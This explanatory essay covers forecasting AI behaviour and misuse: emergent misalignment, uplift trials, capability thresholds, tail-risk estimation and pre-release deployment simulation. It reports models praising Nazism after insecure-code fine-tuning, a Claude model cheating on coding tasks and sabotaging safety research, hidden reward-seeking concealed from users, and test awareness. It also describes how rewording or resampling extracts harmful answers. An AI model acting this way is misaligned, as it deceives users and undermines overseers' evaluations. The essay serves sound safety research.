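A model's abilities don't determine how it will behave. The best-known surprise about behaviour came when Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, to test whether the models could describe this habit. They also asked the models how well aligned they were with human values, and the models gave themselves much lower scores than before the training. *On Emergent Misalignment*, an essay about the discovery, quotes Betley's account that the team then checked whether the models really were misaligned and found that they were.

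*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026) gives the full results of an experiment in fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model some further training. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It claimed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous or illegal advice. On a set of selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1 the figure was about 50%.

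Betley and colleagues ran several controls to find the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning a model to stop refusing harmful requests. The most informative control kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it, for instance for teaching purposes. This largely eliminated the broad misalignment, so the code can't be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the assistant's apparent intent, which is malicious if it secretly adds a flaw to a user's program but not if the user asked for one.

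Their percentages come from a few questions that the team chose, with GPT-4o grading the answers, so they don't measure how often ordinary users would encounter harm. Betley and colleagues caution that their tests may not predict a model's ability to cause harm in practical situations. The rate of misaligned answers also depended heavily on the form of the question. Asking for answers in the format of Python code raised the rate, and revealed misalignment in some models that had shown none on the original questions. The team also produced models that misbehaved only when a request contained a particular trigger, such as a specific word. A developer that checked such a model with a few ordinary questions could easily have judged it safe.

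Other groups have since produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports, with rates of up to 40%. These experiments are somewhat artificial, because a developer would not normally deliberately train a model on thousands of bad answers. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, describes two cases closer to real development. In one, Anthropic researchers let a Claude model practise on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also developed bad behaviour unrelated to coding, and it tried to sabotage safety research when the researchers used it for that work.

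The other case involved models that Anthropic had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure what they could do without safeguards. Researchers later found some unintended misalignment in these models. The public never had access to them, but Anthropic was using them internally to help develop other models.

### Did anyone expect it?

Because people often claim after a surprising result that they expected it all along, Betley's team surveyed researchers before publishing. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes the main public description of the survey, which Evans wrote in the social media thread announcing the findings. Respondents who did not know the results read a long list of possible experimental outcomes, including the real ones, and judged how surprising each would be. Overall, they found the real outcomes highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and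 the hostility to humans.

Hiding the real results in a list was a good way to avoid hindsight. It also made the respondents' task easier than a developer's, because they only had to recognise the outcome as plausible, while a developer would have had to think of it. But Evans's description doesn't include the number of respondents or their ratings, and he calls it "a little survey" in the 80,000 Hours interview. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, which reports follow-up experiments, treats the responses as a sign of "an alarming gap" in the understanding of alignment. An informal survey can't support that conclusion by itself. The lack of any earlier published prediction is better evidence, and the team write in the supplement to the *Nature* paper that they know of none.

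How far researchers failed to foresee emergent misalignment depends on how narrowly one defines the behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, mention work from 2023 showing that further training can weaken a model's alignment even when the new examples are harmless. One commentator quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment* had predicted that tampering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, and was still surprised by the result. Before 2025, developers therefore had good reason to recheck a model's general behaviour after any fine-tuning, but no particular reason to expect that training it on bad code would lead it to praise Hitler.

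### From explanation to prediction

Once people knew about the effect, they made some successful predictions about it. *On Emergent Misalignment* predicted that stronger models would, for the time being, show it more strongly. The later results for GPT-4.1 fit that prediction, as does the finding in the *Nature* supplement that the much smaller GPT-4o-mini showed almost no effect. The essay also reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 gave an 85% chance that the effect would occur in a base model, and Betley and colleagues later found it in one. Two correct predictions are a short track record, but they suggest that discovering a new kind of behaviour makes its variants easier to predict.

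In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans suggests a partial explanation, which is that fine-tuning changes the assistant character that the model portrays. Training text contains many characters who are malicious in general, but hardly any who are kind and honest about everything except the security of Python code, so the generally malicious character may be easier for the model to learn. Measurements inside models give this idea some support. OpenAI researchers found a pattern of internal activity that they linked to a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this pattern, which then became active on questions unrelated to code.

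In June 2026 Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which questions a model would answer badly after it was fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples. Before the fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, while it read 1,414 ordinary questions and 320 from a test of harmfulness. These activations explained between 20% and 50% of the variation between questions in how aligned the answers were after the fine-tuning.

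This kind of foresight is limited. Zhang and colleagues had to fit a statistical model to the fine-tuned model's scores to find the relationship, which they then checked on questions they had held back. A developer would therefore have to finish the fine-tuning and grade many answers before it could predict the rest. These predictions could help the developer find the questions on which an altered model behaves worst, but they would not show beforehand whether a new set of training examples is dangerous.

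Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted answers also caused broad misalignment, which is hard to explain if the model is simply picking up malicious intent. Screening the training data for bad answers would not have removed the upvoted ones.

Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model's successful attempts at a task, can also produce unintended tendencies. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans describes examples from Anthropic's research in which a user asked a model about its goals. The model wrote in its reasoning that it really wanted as much reward as possible, then told the user that it aimed to be a helpful assistant. A developer could look for such a tendency while it is still weak by testing versions of a model from different stages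 of training. The developer could teach each version that its grader rewards one thing and its users want another, then check whether later versions do what the grader rewards more often.

More varied training would probably encourage reward-seeking, even if the total amount of training stayed the same. Suppose a model makes 10,000 practice attempts, spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind of task has 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If the developer spreads the same attempts over 1,000 kinds of task, the trick has only ten chances. A strategy of working out what the grader will score highly can earn a reward in all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

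A developer could test this prediction by training some copies of a model on a few kinds of task and others on many, then comparing them. If the prediction holds, developers who use varied training to make models more versatile would know of a specific tendency to look for before release.

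## Can misuse be predicted?

Misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, is harder to forecast than error because it depends on what people decide to do. A chatbot can invent court cases even when the user wants real ones. A fraudster who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, try another company's model, or combine the model's answers with non-AI tools. A developer's estimate of how often ordinary queries to its own model produce harmful answers doesn't account for these options.

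### Access, intent, capability and defences

A forecast of misuse has to combine at least four quantities. Access is the number of people who can use a suitable model. Intent is the share of them who will attempt a particular harm in a given year. Capability is the share of those people who could carry it out with the model's help but not without it. Defences determine what share of this last group gets past every obstacle, from the model's filters to a bank's fraud checks and the police. Multiplying the four gives the expected number of successful attempts a year that the model made possible. The figures below are invented.

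| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access: people who can use the model | 3 million | 10 million | 30 million |
| Intent: share who try | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 |
| Capability: share the model enables | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Defences: share who get past them | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| Successful misuses a year | 0.03 | 2.7 | 270 |

Each low estimate is about a third of the middle one, and each high estimate is about three times the middle one. Yet the low column gives one success in 33 years and the high column gives 270 a year, which is 9,000 times as many.

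The four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a threefold uncertainty either way in each link becomes about a ninefold uncertainty either way in the forecast. The forecast then ranges from about one case every three years to two a month. But in practice the links affect each other. When one company tightens its filters, the most determined users may move to a rival, so total misuse would fall by less than a test of the filters suggests.

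*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a chain of this kind, with six parameters, to estimate the risk that one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. The estimates draw on past cases, interviews with experts and a forecasting survey. Righetti put the yearly chance at 0.15% without more capable AI. It would rise to 1.0% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work and could also help plan an attack, and if nobody added safeguards. The 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% without more capable AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. The top of each range is at least 70 times the bottom, and the first range includes the higher estimate of 1.0%.

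Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. Righetti and the reviewers agree fairly well that such AI would multiply the risk six or seven times, but they are very unsure how large the risk would be without it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven separate studies would be, because they all worked within the same model. A developer could still use the ratio to decide whether an ability calls for stronger safeguards, though an insurer couldn't use it to set a premium.

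### GPT-2 and the misuse that didn't come

OpenAI made an early public forecast of misuse in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 and withheld the larger versions. It feared that people would use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released the smallest of four versions immediately, the next two in May and August, and the largest in November. The delay gave OpenAI time to study each version before releasing a bigger one, and gave everyone else time to get used to convincing machine-written text.

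OpenAI divided the people it worried about into three groups: unskilled people with few resources, moderately skilled programmers who might build a tool for spam, and well-funded groups such as those working for states. It watched public forums where the first two groups gather. Some people there talked about misusing GPT-2, though the talk had declined by mid-May, and OpenAI believed it was mostly a response to press coverage. OpenAI found a few explicit plans but no sign that anyone was writing the code to carry them out. It concluded that the first two groups were a less immediate threat than it had thought. It could say much less about states, whose activities are hard to observe, though it knew several governments had experimented with language models.

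This outcome doesn't settle whether the forecast was wrong. OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 may have prevented some of the misuse the company had warned about. But students elsewhere built and published a similar model during those months, partly to show that they could, so OpenAI had limited control over access. A likelier explanation is that GPT-2 wasn't capable enough. Solaiman and colleagues note that it was still difficult to get consistently convincing text from the model without a lot of human supervision.

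Their better prediction was that an easy-to-use interface could let unskilled people do harm, though they found it hard to say when. ChatGPT gave the public such an interface in late 2022. By September 2026, influence operations were one of seven kinds of misuse covered in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In 2019 OpenAI had been right about the kind of harm but several years early about the timing.

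### Does the model help a novice?

Researchers use uplift studies to measure how much a model adds to people's ability to cause harm, comparing what they can do with the model and without it. A model that can answer expert-level biology questions may still add little, because a novice could have found the same information online or may not be able to act on it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory, which ran between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants had up to 39 four-hour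 sessions to work on five tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

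Only nine people finished the core sequence, so the trial could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time. However, a rough calculation from the two completion rates gives a 95% range for the models' effect, from lowering the completion rate by about ten percentage points to raising it by about seven. A ten-point increase, as in Righetti's scenario, therefore looks unlikely for those participants and models, on tasks that were simpler than a real project.

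The transcripts help explain the result. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for some procedures but often made mistakes in the task that required the most precise details, and novices have trouble spotting such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the people using models came to see them as less helpful, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped them.

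Before the trial, subject experts and superforecasters predicted that models would more than double the completion rate, from 12% in the internet group to 27% in the model group. Both figures were too high. Forecasters have usually underestimated how well models will do on tests, so this overestimate suggests that people expect too much from a test score when predicting how well someone will do with a model's advice.

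The trial can't show how much later models would help a novice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, since models, the tools around them and people's skill in using them were all changing. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, and left out experienced biologists, who might get more from the same answers. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly learn only from a teacher or long practice. One of the trial's results supports them, since 55% of the internet group managed to grow cells, a task thought to require a lot of tacit knowledge. But the later tasks proved harder than the researchers had expected.

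Uplift trials are also slow, which makes them hard to rely on before release. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. Anthropic released new versions of its most capable model in June, September and November 2026. An eight-week trial would take up most of the time between two of these releases, and if the analysis took another six months, the company would have replaced the model before the results were ready.

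### Capability thresholds

Developers therefore use quicker tests and set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, and in November 2026 it came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2.

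*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence for the November decision. Teams of experts used the model on two research scenarios with a limit of 16 hours. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 days in the equivalent test of the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants, 13 in one scenario and 14 in the other said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

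Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each of these system cards at length, agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold. But he complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have counted as crossing it. Each model does moderately better than the last, and the company decides whether the improvement is enough. He expects a model to improve suddenly at some point, perhaps because someone finds a way around its typical mistakes, and he doubts that these tests will reveal the jump beforehand.

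His doubt is reasonable, although it isn't evidence that such a jump is close. One bad step can make a research plan fail, so feasibility scores could stay low for several model generations and then rise quickly, as scores on all-or-nothing tests can. If the low scores come from a few recurring errors of judgement, a user who can correct those errors may already get better results than the expert teams did. Testing each step separately would give more warning than giving the whole plan a single score.

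Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also changed the definition of the threshold for novel weapons. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and leaves out other ways it might help. A company may have good reasons to make a definition more precise, but a finding of "not crossed" under the new wording can't be compared directly with one under the old.

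A threshold concerns what a model can do, but the risk also depends on who can use it and what safeguards prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in a similar way in June. In this new form of staged release, the company withholds some abilities from most users instead of withholding the larger model from everyone.

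Filters can't always tell malicious users from legitimate ones, because a harmful request can look like ordinary research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that cut the number of biology questions passed to a less capable model by about 85%, after the filters had caught many innocent questions about health and education. Filters can also be off when people assume they are on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological safeguards did not run on some contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. Anyone forecasting misuse during that period would have assumed a defence that was partly missing, though the gap doesn't show that anyone misused the models.

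### Forecasts and recorded misuse

In 2023 Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, listed dangerous abilities that future models might have, including designing biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation and attacking computer systems. Because such abilities could appear unexpectedly, they wanted developers to assess the risks before release and again whenever important new information emerged. All three correspond to areas in Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The report's other four areas are surveillance, fraud, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on another's output).

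People predicted the general kinds of misuse well, but were less accurate about the details. In the cases Anthropic investigated, AI changed attacks more by letting attackers work faster and against more targets at every stage of an operation than by producing large numbers of new ways to break into computers, which Anthropic says many commentators worry about. Lone operators ran campaigns against many victims that would have required a skilled team a year earlier. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had let AI carry out much of an attack by itself. By the following September it had found the same approach among every type of attacker it investigated. An attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, so the three groups OpenAI described in 2019 would be much harder to tell apart today.

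The biological cases also differed from the usual scenario of a novice working alone. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports five cases of research that could have contributed to weapons, after which Anthropic banned accounts. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, describes them in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* as examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Such people already have laboratories and training, so Hong's trial provides little evidence about how much a model would help them.

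Threat reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse occurs, but poor evidence of how often it occurs. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says that they aren't typical. It can report only what it noticed on its own service, which leaves out anything people do with open-weight models. Only one case, of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos. Their stronger safeguards may be the reason, but the first of these models was public for only about the last three months of the period covered.

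Common forms of misuse often require much less from a model. One of Anthropic's cases was a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users. In the winter of 2025–26, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. People had made such images with other software for years, so this kind of harm was no surprise. Grok made it possible with a short request, on a social network where many people wanted to do it and little stopped them. When access is easy, intent is common and defences are weak, a developer can expect a great deal of misuse without a precise forecast.

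In software security, a forecast of the share of flaws that attackers exploit could be correct even as the harm grew. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers exploit 1.4% of recorded software flaws, and that AI raises the annual number of recorded flaws from 50,000 to 100,000. If the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws rises from 700 to 1,400. Even that number wouldn't measure how many people were harmed, since one flaw in widely used software can affect millions.

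Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that AI's ability to find flaws might ultimately help defenders more than attackers, provided defenders found and fixed flaws more effectively than attackers could exploit them. If attackers kept exploiting a constant share of recorded flaws, that wouldn't be enough to confirm this, since the share would also stay constant if both sides had sped up equally. A constant share would still help defenders plan. In the invented example, they could expect attackers to exploit about 14 of the next 1,000 recorded flaws, though they would have to work out which ones to fix first.

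## Can a small test reveal rare failures?

A developer that knows which kind of harm to look for must still find out how often it will happen, and the worst failures may be too rare to appear in any test it can practically run. Suppose it asks a model 1,000 questions drawn at random from those users will ask, and none of the answers is harmful. The true failure rate could still be 0.3%. Each answer would then have a 0.997 probability of being harmless, so the probability of 1,000 harmless answers would be 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. A higher rate would make this result less likely, so 0.3% is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

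After *n* clean tests the limit is about 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no complications at all. For a language model, it gives these limits:

| Clean tests | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures in a million queries | Failures in a billion queries |
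|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | up to 3,000 | up to 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | up to 30 | up to 30,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | fewer than 1 | up to 300 |

The true numbers may be much lower, or zero. The rule also requires independent tests, so 1,000 rewordings of one question wouldn't count as 1,000 tests. Estimating a rare failure rate takes more tests than setting an upper limit on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error a tenth that size, takes about ten million answers.

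### Elicitation probability

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, without any tricks to get past their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Even for Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Counting failures also ignores useful information, because some harmless answers come much closer to being harmful than others.

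Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, used this hidden variation to make forecasts. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows a specified bad behaviour. From the elicitation probabilities of *n* queries, they calculate three measures of risk:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the queries.
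- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

A model can have a low worst-query risk but a high aggregate risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the worst-query risk is 0.001%, but the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one query causes a failure, is 63%.

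### The Gumbel-tail method

To forecast the worst query among many from a test on a few, Jones and colleagues first give each test query a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

where p is its elicitation probability and the logarithms are natural ones. A higher score means a higher risk. Taking the logarithm twice puts probabilities of one in a billion and one in two on a manageable scale.

They then take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 can be expected to reach the highest score, and about one in 100 to reach the tenth highest. Through these ten points they fit a straight line,

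log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, they find the score at which the line gives S = 1/*n* and convert it back into a probability.

Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that becomes a straight line when plotted this way. Jones and colleagues argue informally from scaling laws that elicitation scores should be of the Gumbel type. They didn't prove this, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

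Suppose −log p is 10 for the worst of 100 queries and 7 for the worst of 1,000. If the trend is a straight line, each tenfold increase in queries adds the same amount to ψ and so multiplies −log p by the same factor, here 0.7.

| Queries | −log p of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 3% |
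| 1 million | 2.4 | 9% |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 44% |

If the developer had sampled only one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries, it would have had about a 0.3% chance of seeing a bad one. But if the line holds, there is roughly a 40% chance of at least one bad answer across 100,000 queries. The method can therefore warn of failures that an ordinary test would almost certainly have missed.

The line's forecast is also much more precise than the rule of three. After 1,000 clean answers, the rule allows up to 300 bad ones in the next 100,000, while the line predicts fewer than one on average. This extra precision depends on the line staying straight beyond the test data. The last row of the table extends the line a millionfold, but Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to a thousandfold.

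### How accurate were the forecasts?

Their main experiments concerned misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries designed to extract instructions from a model. The researchers divided these into small test sets and large sets that stood in for deployment, so they could compare each forecast with the true figure. Sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken a lot of computation, so in most experiments they recorded the probability that a model gave to one fixed sentence containing a key instruction, or to a keyword in that sentence.

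When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. For worst-query risk, across a range of test and deployment sizes, 72% were that close. These worst-query forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

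The average error for worst-query risk was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors were small in absolute terms. Larger tests reduced the average error from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

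In a smaller experiment that was more relevant to developers, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword. In some cases, no test query had an elicitation probability above 50%, but a query in the larger set did. The method predicted this in 75% of those cases, so a developer relying on it would have had no warning in the rest.

Jones and colleagues also tried queries that were not attacks. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set a model up for a job such as sales or medical advice, and asked multiple-choice questions about topics such as resisting shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for forecasts made with the bell curve. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may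 not match what it does in open-ended work.

### When the test misses the worst queries

In the misuse experiments, one model wrote both the test queries and the deployment queries from the same instructions. Real users' queries are much more varied. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a type of prompt that makes a model comply with a forbidden request and appears once in a hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion real queries would contain about a hundred. If the model's scores on common prompts don't reflect this weakness, extrapolating from them won't reveal it.

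Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 test prompts was about 60 times too low.

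Jones's forecasts were more often too high. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis of the errors suggests why the results differ. When the line is fitted to ten scores, random noise tends to make the forecast too high, while missing a rare kind of prompt in the test makes it too low. Noise may have mattered more for Jones's queries, which were fairly uniform, and missing kinds of prompt may have mattered more in WildChat. A curved tail can also make the forecast too high or too low. Developers should therefore be wary of treating the method's tendency to overestimate as a safety margin.

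Users also adapt, which Jones and colleagues did not study. Someone who finds a query with a 3% elicitation probability has a nearly 80% chance of getting the answer if they send it 50 times. Rewording can work even better. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each harmful request, with no attempt to defeat safeguards. One request, about spreading xenophobia, had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, but one of its paraphrases had a 19% chance. Someone who keeps rewording a refused request is searching for a query that works, so a forecast for random queries will understate what they can find.

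Replaying past conversations, as OpenAI does, brings the test closer to real use, but a failure that is rare in real conversations will be rare in the replay too.

All these calculations require someone to specify the behaviour first, and developers had little reason to look for emergent misalignment before its discovery. Elicitation probabilities can help developers predict how often a behaviour will occur only if they have already thought of that behaviour.

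*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It uses Turing's method for estimating the chance that a birdwatcher's next sighting will be of a new species. Situations in which people use a model take the place of species, and the method estimates how much of that use falls in situations the data barely cover. A developer could tell from a high figure that its test was too narrow, but not what would go wrong. The developer would also have to decide what counts as a single situation, which is much harder for a general chatbot than for a machine with one job.

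### Estimating rare outputs with fewer samples

Several groups have found ways to measure rare failures with less computation. Most use some form of importance sampling, which means making the failure more common on purpose and then correcting the estimate to account for that. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, searched for inputs likely to produce a chosen output in small models. This gave better estimates than both ordinary sampling and extrapolation from the models' internal numbers.

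Angell and colleagues apply the idea to a model's answers. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and give each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the unsafe version was 2,000 times more likely than the real model to produce each of them. The estimated rate of harmful answers for the real model is 100 × (1/2,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, a developer who sampled 500 answers from the real model instead would have about a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

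In their experiments, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also removes a weakness in Jones's main experiments by measuring the chance of any answer that a judge considers harmful, rather than only the chance of one fixed sentence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise suggests using better estimates of individual probabilities as inputs to Jones's forecasts.

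The method needs access to a model's weights, which developers have but outside testers of closed models usually don't. The judge is a language model and can be wrong. Angell and colleagues tested only small models, on single questions and without extended reasoning. They also used 30% of their paraphrased requests to forecast the worst risk in the other 70%, with good results. But the second set was only about twice as large as the first, and paraphrases of the same request could appear in both.

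Kim and colleagues used the fact that failures cluster to measure low error rates more efficiently. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. On one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. By learning which values caused errors and sampling those more often, they needed up to 156 times fewer answers for an equally precise estimate. Two models that both scored above 99.9% on another problem had error rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. The method needs a list of everything that can vary in a question, which nobody has for ordinary conversation.

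Outsiders can estimate some rare behaviours without access to a model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of searching for prompts that make models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. If each round of the search keeps the worst 10% of prompts and generates more like them, three rounds reach behaviour that only one prompt in 1,000 would cause. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, a mathematical procedure assembled the prompts from tokens, so the results can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often users would see such answers.

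Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, then train the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the test set to the deployment set. In a game where users try to extract a secret password, this training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model cut the squared error about threefold.

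A model trained this way could learn to improve its score without becoming safer. The score in the password game covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a model both before and after training. The model leaked the password in 388 replies before training and in none afterward. By the rule of three, the trained model could still leak it in as many as about one reply in 2,700.

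## How close do pre-release forecasts come to what users meet?

The most direct way to test whether a developer can predict its model's behaviour is to record a forecast before release and compare it with what the model does afterwards. OpenAI tried this with GPT-5.4 in the spring of 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called deployment simulation, and reports where it worked and where it failed.

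They developed it because of three weaknesses in ordinary safety tests. First, test writers can't think of every situation in which a model might misbehave. Second, their prompts are unrepresentative because they choose difficult or hostile requests on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gave an unacceptable answer to about 18% of challenging prompts about harassment. OpenAI's estimate for ordinary conversations was 0.056%, roughly 300 times lower. Third, a model may recognize that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well because it has spotted a test may behave worse with the public.

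### Replaying old conversations

Deployment simulation uses real conversations instead of invented prompts. It has five steps:

1. OpenAI draws a random sample of recent conversations with its current model and cuts each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
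4. For each kind on the list, another model grades the replies under fixed instructions. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI grades a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compares the two figures.

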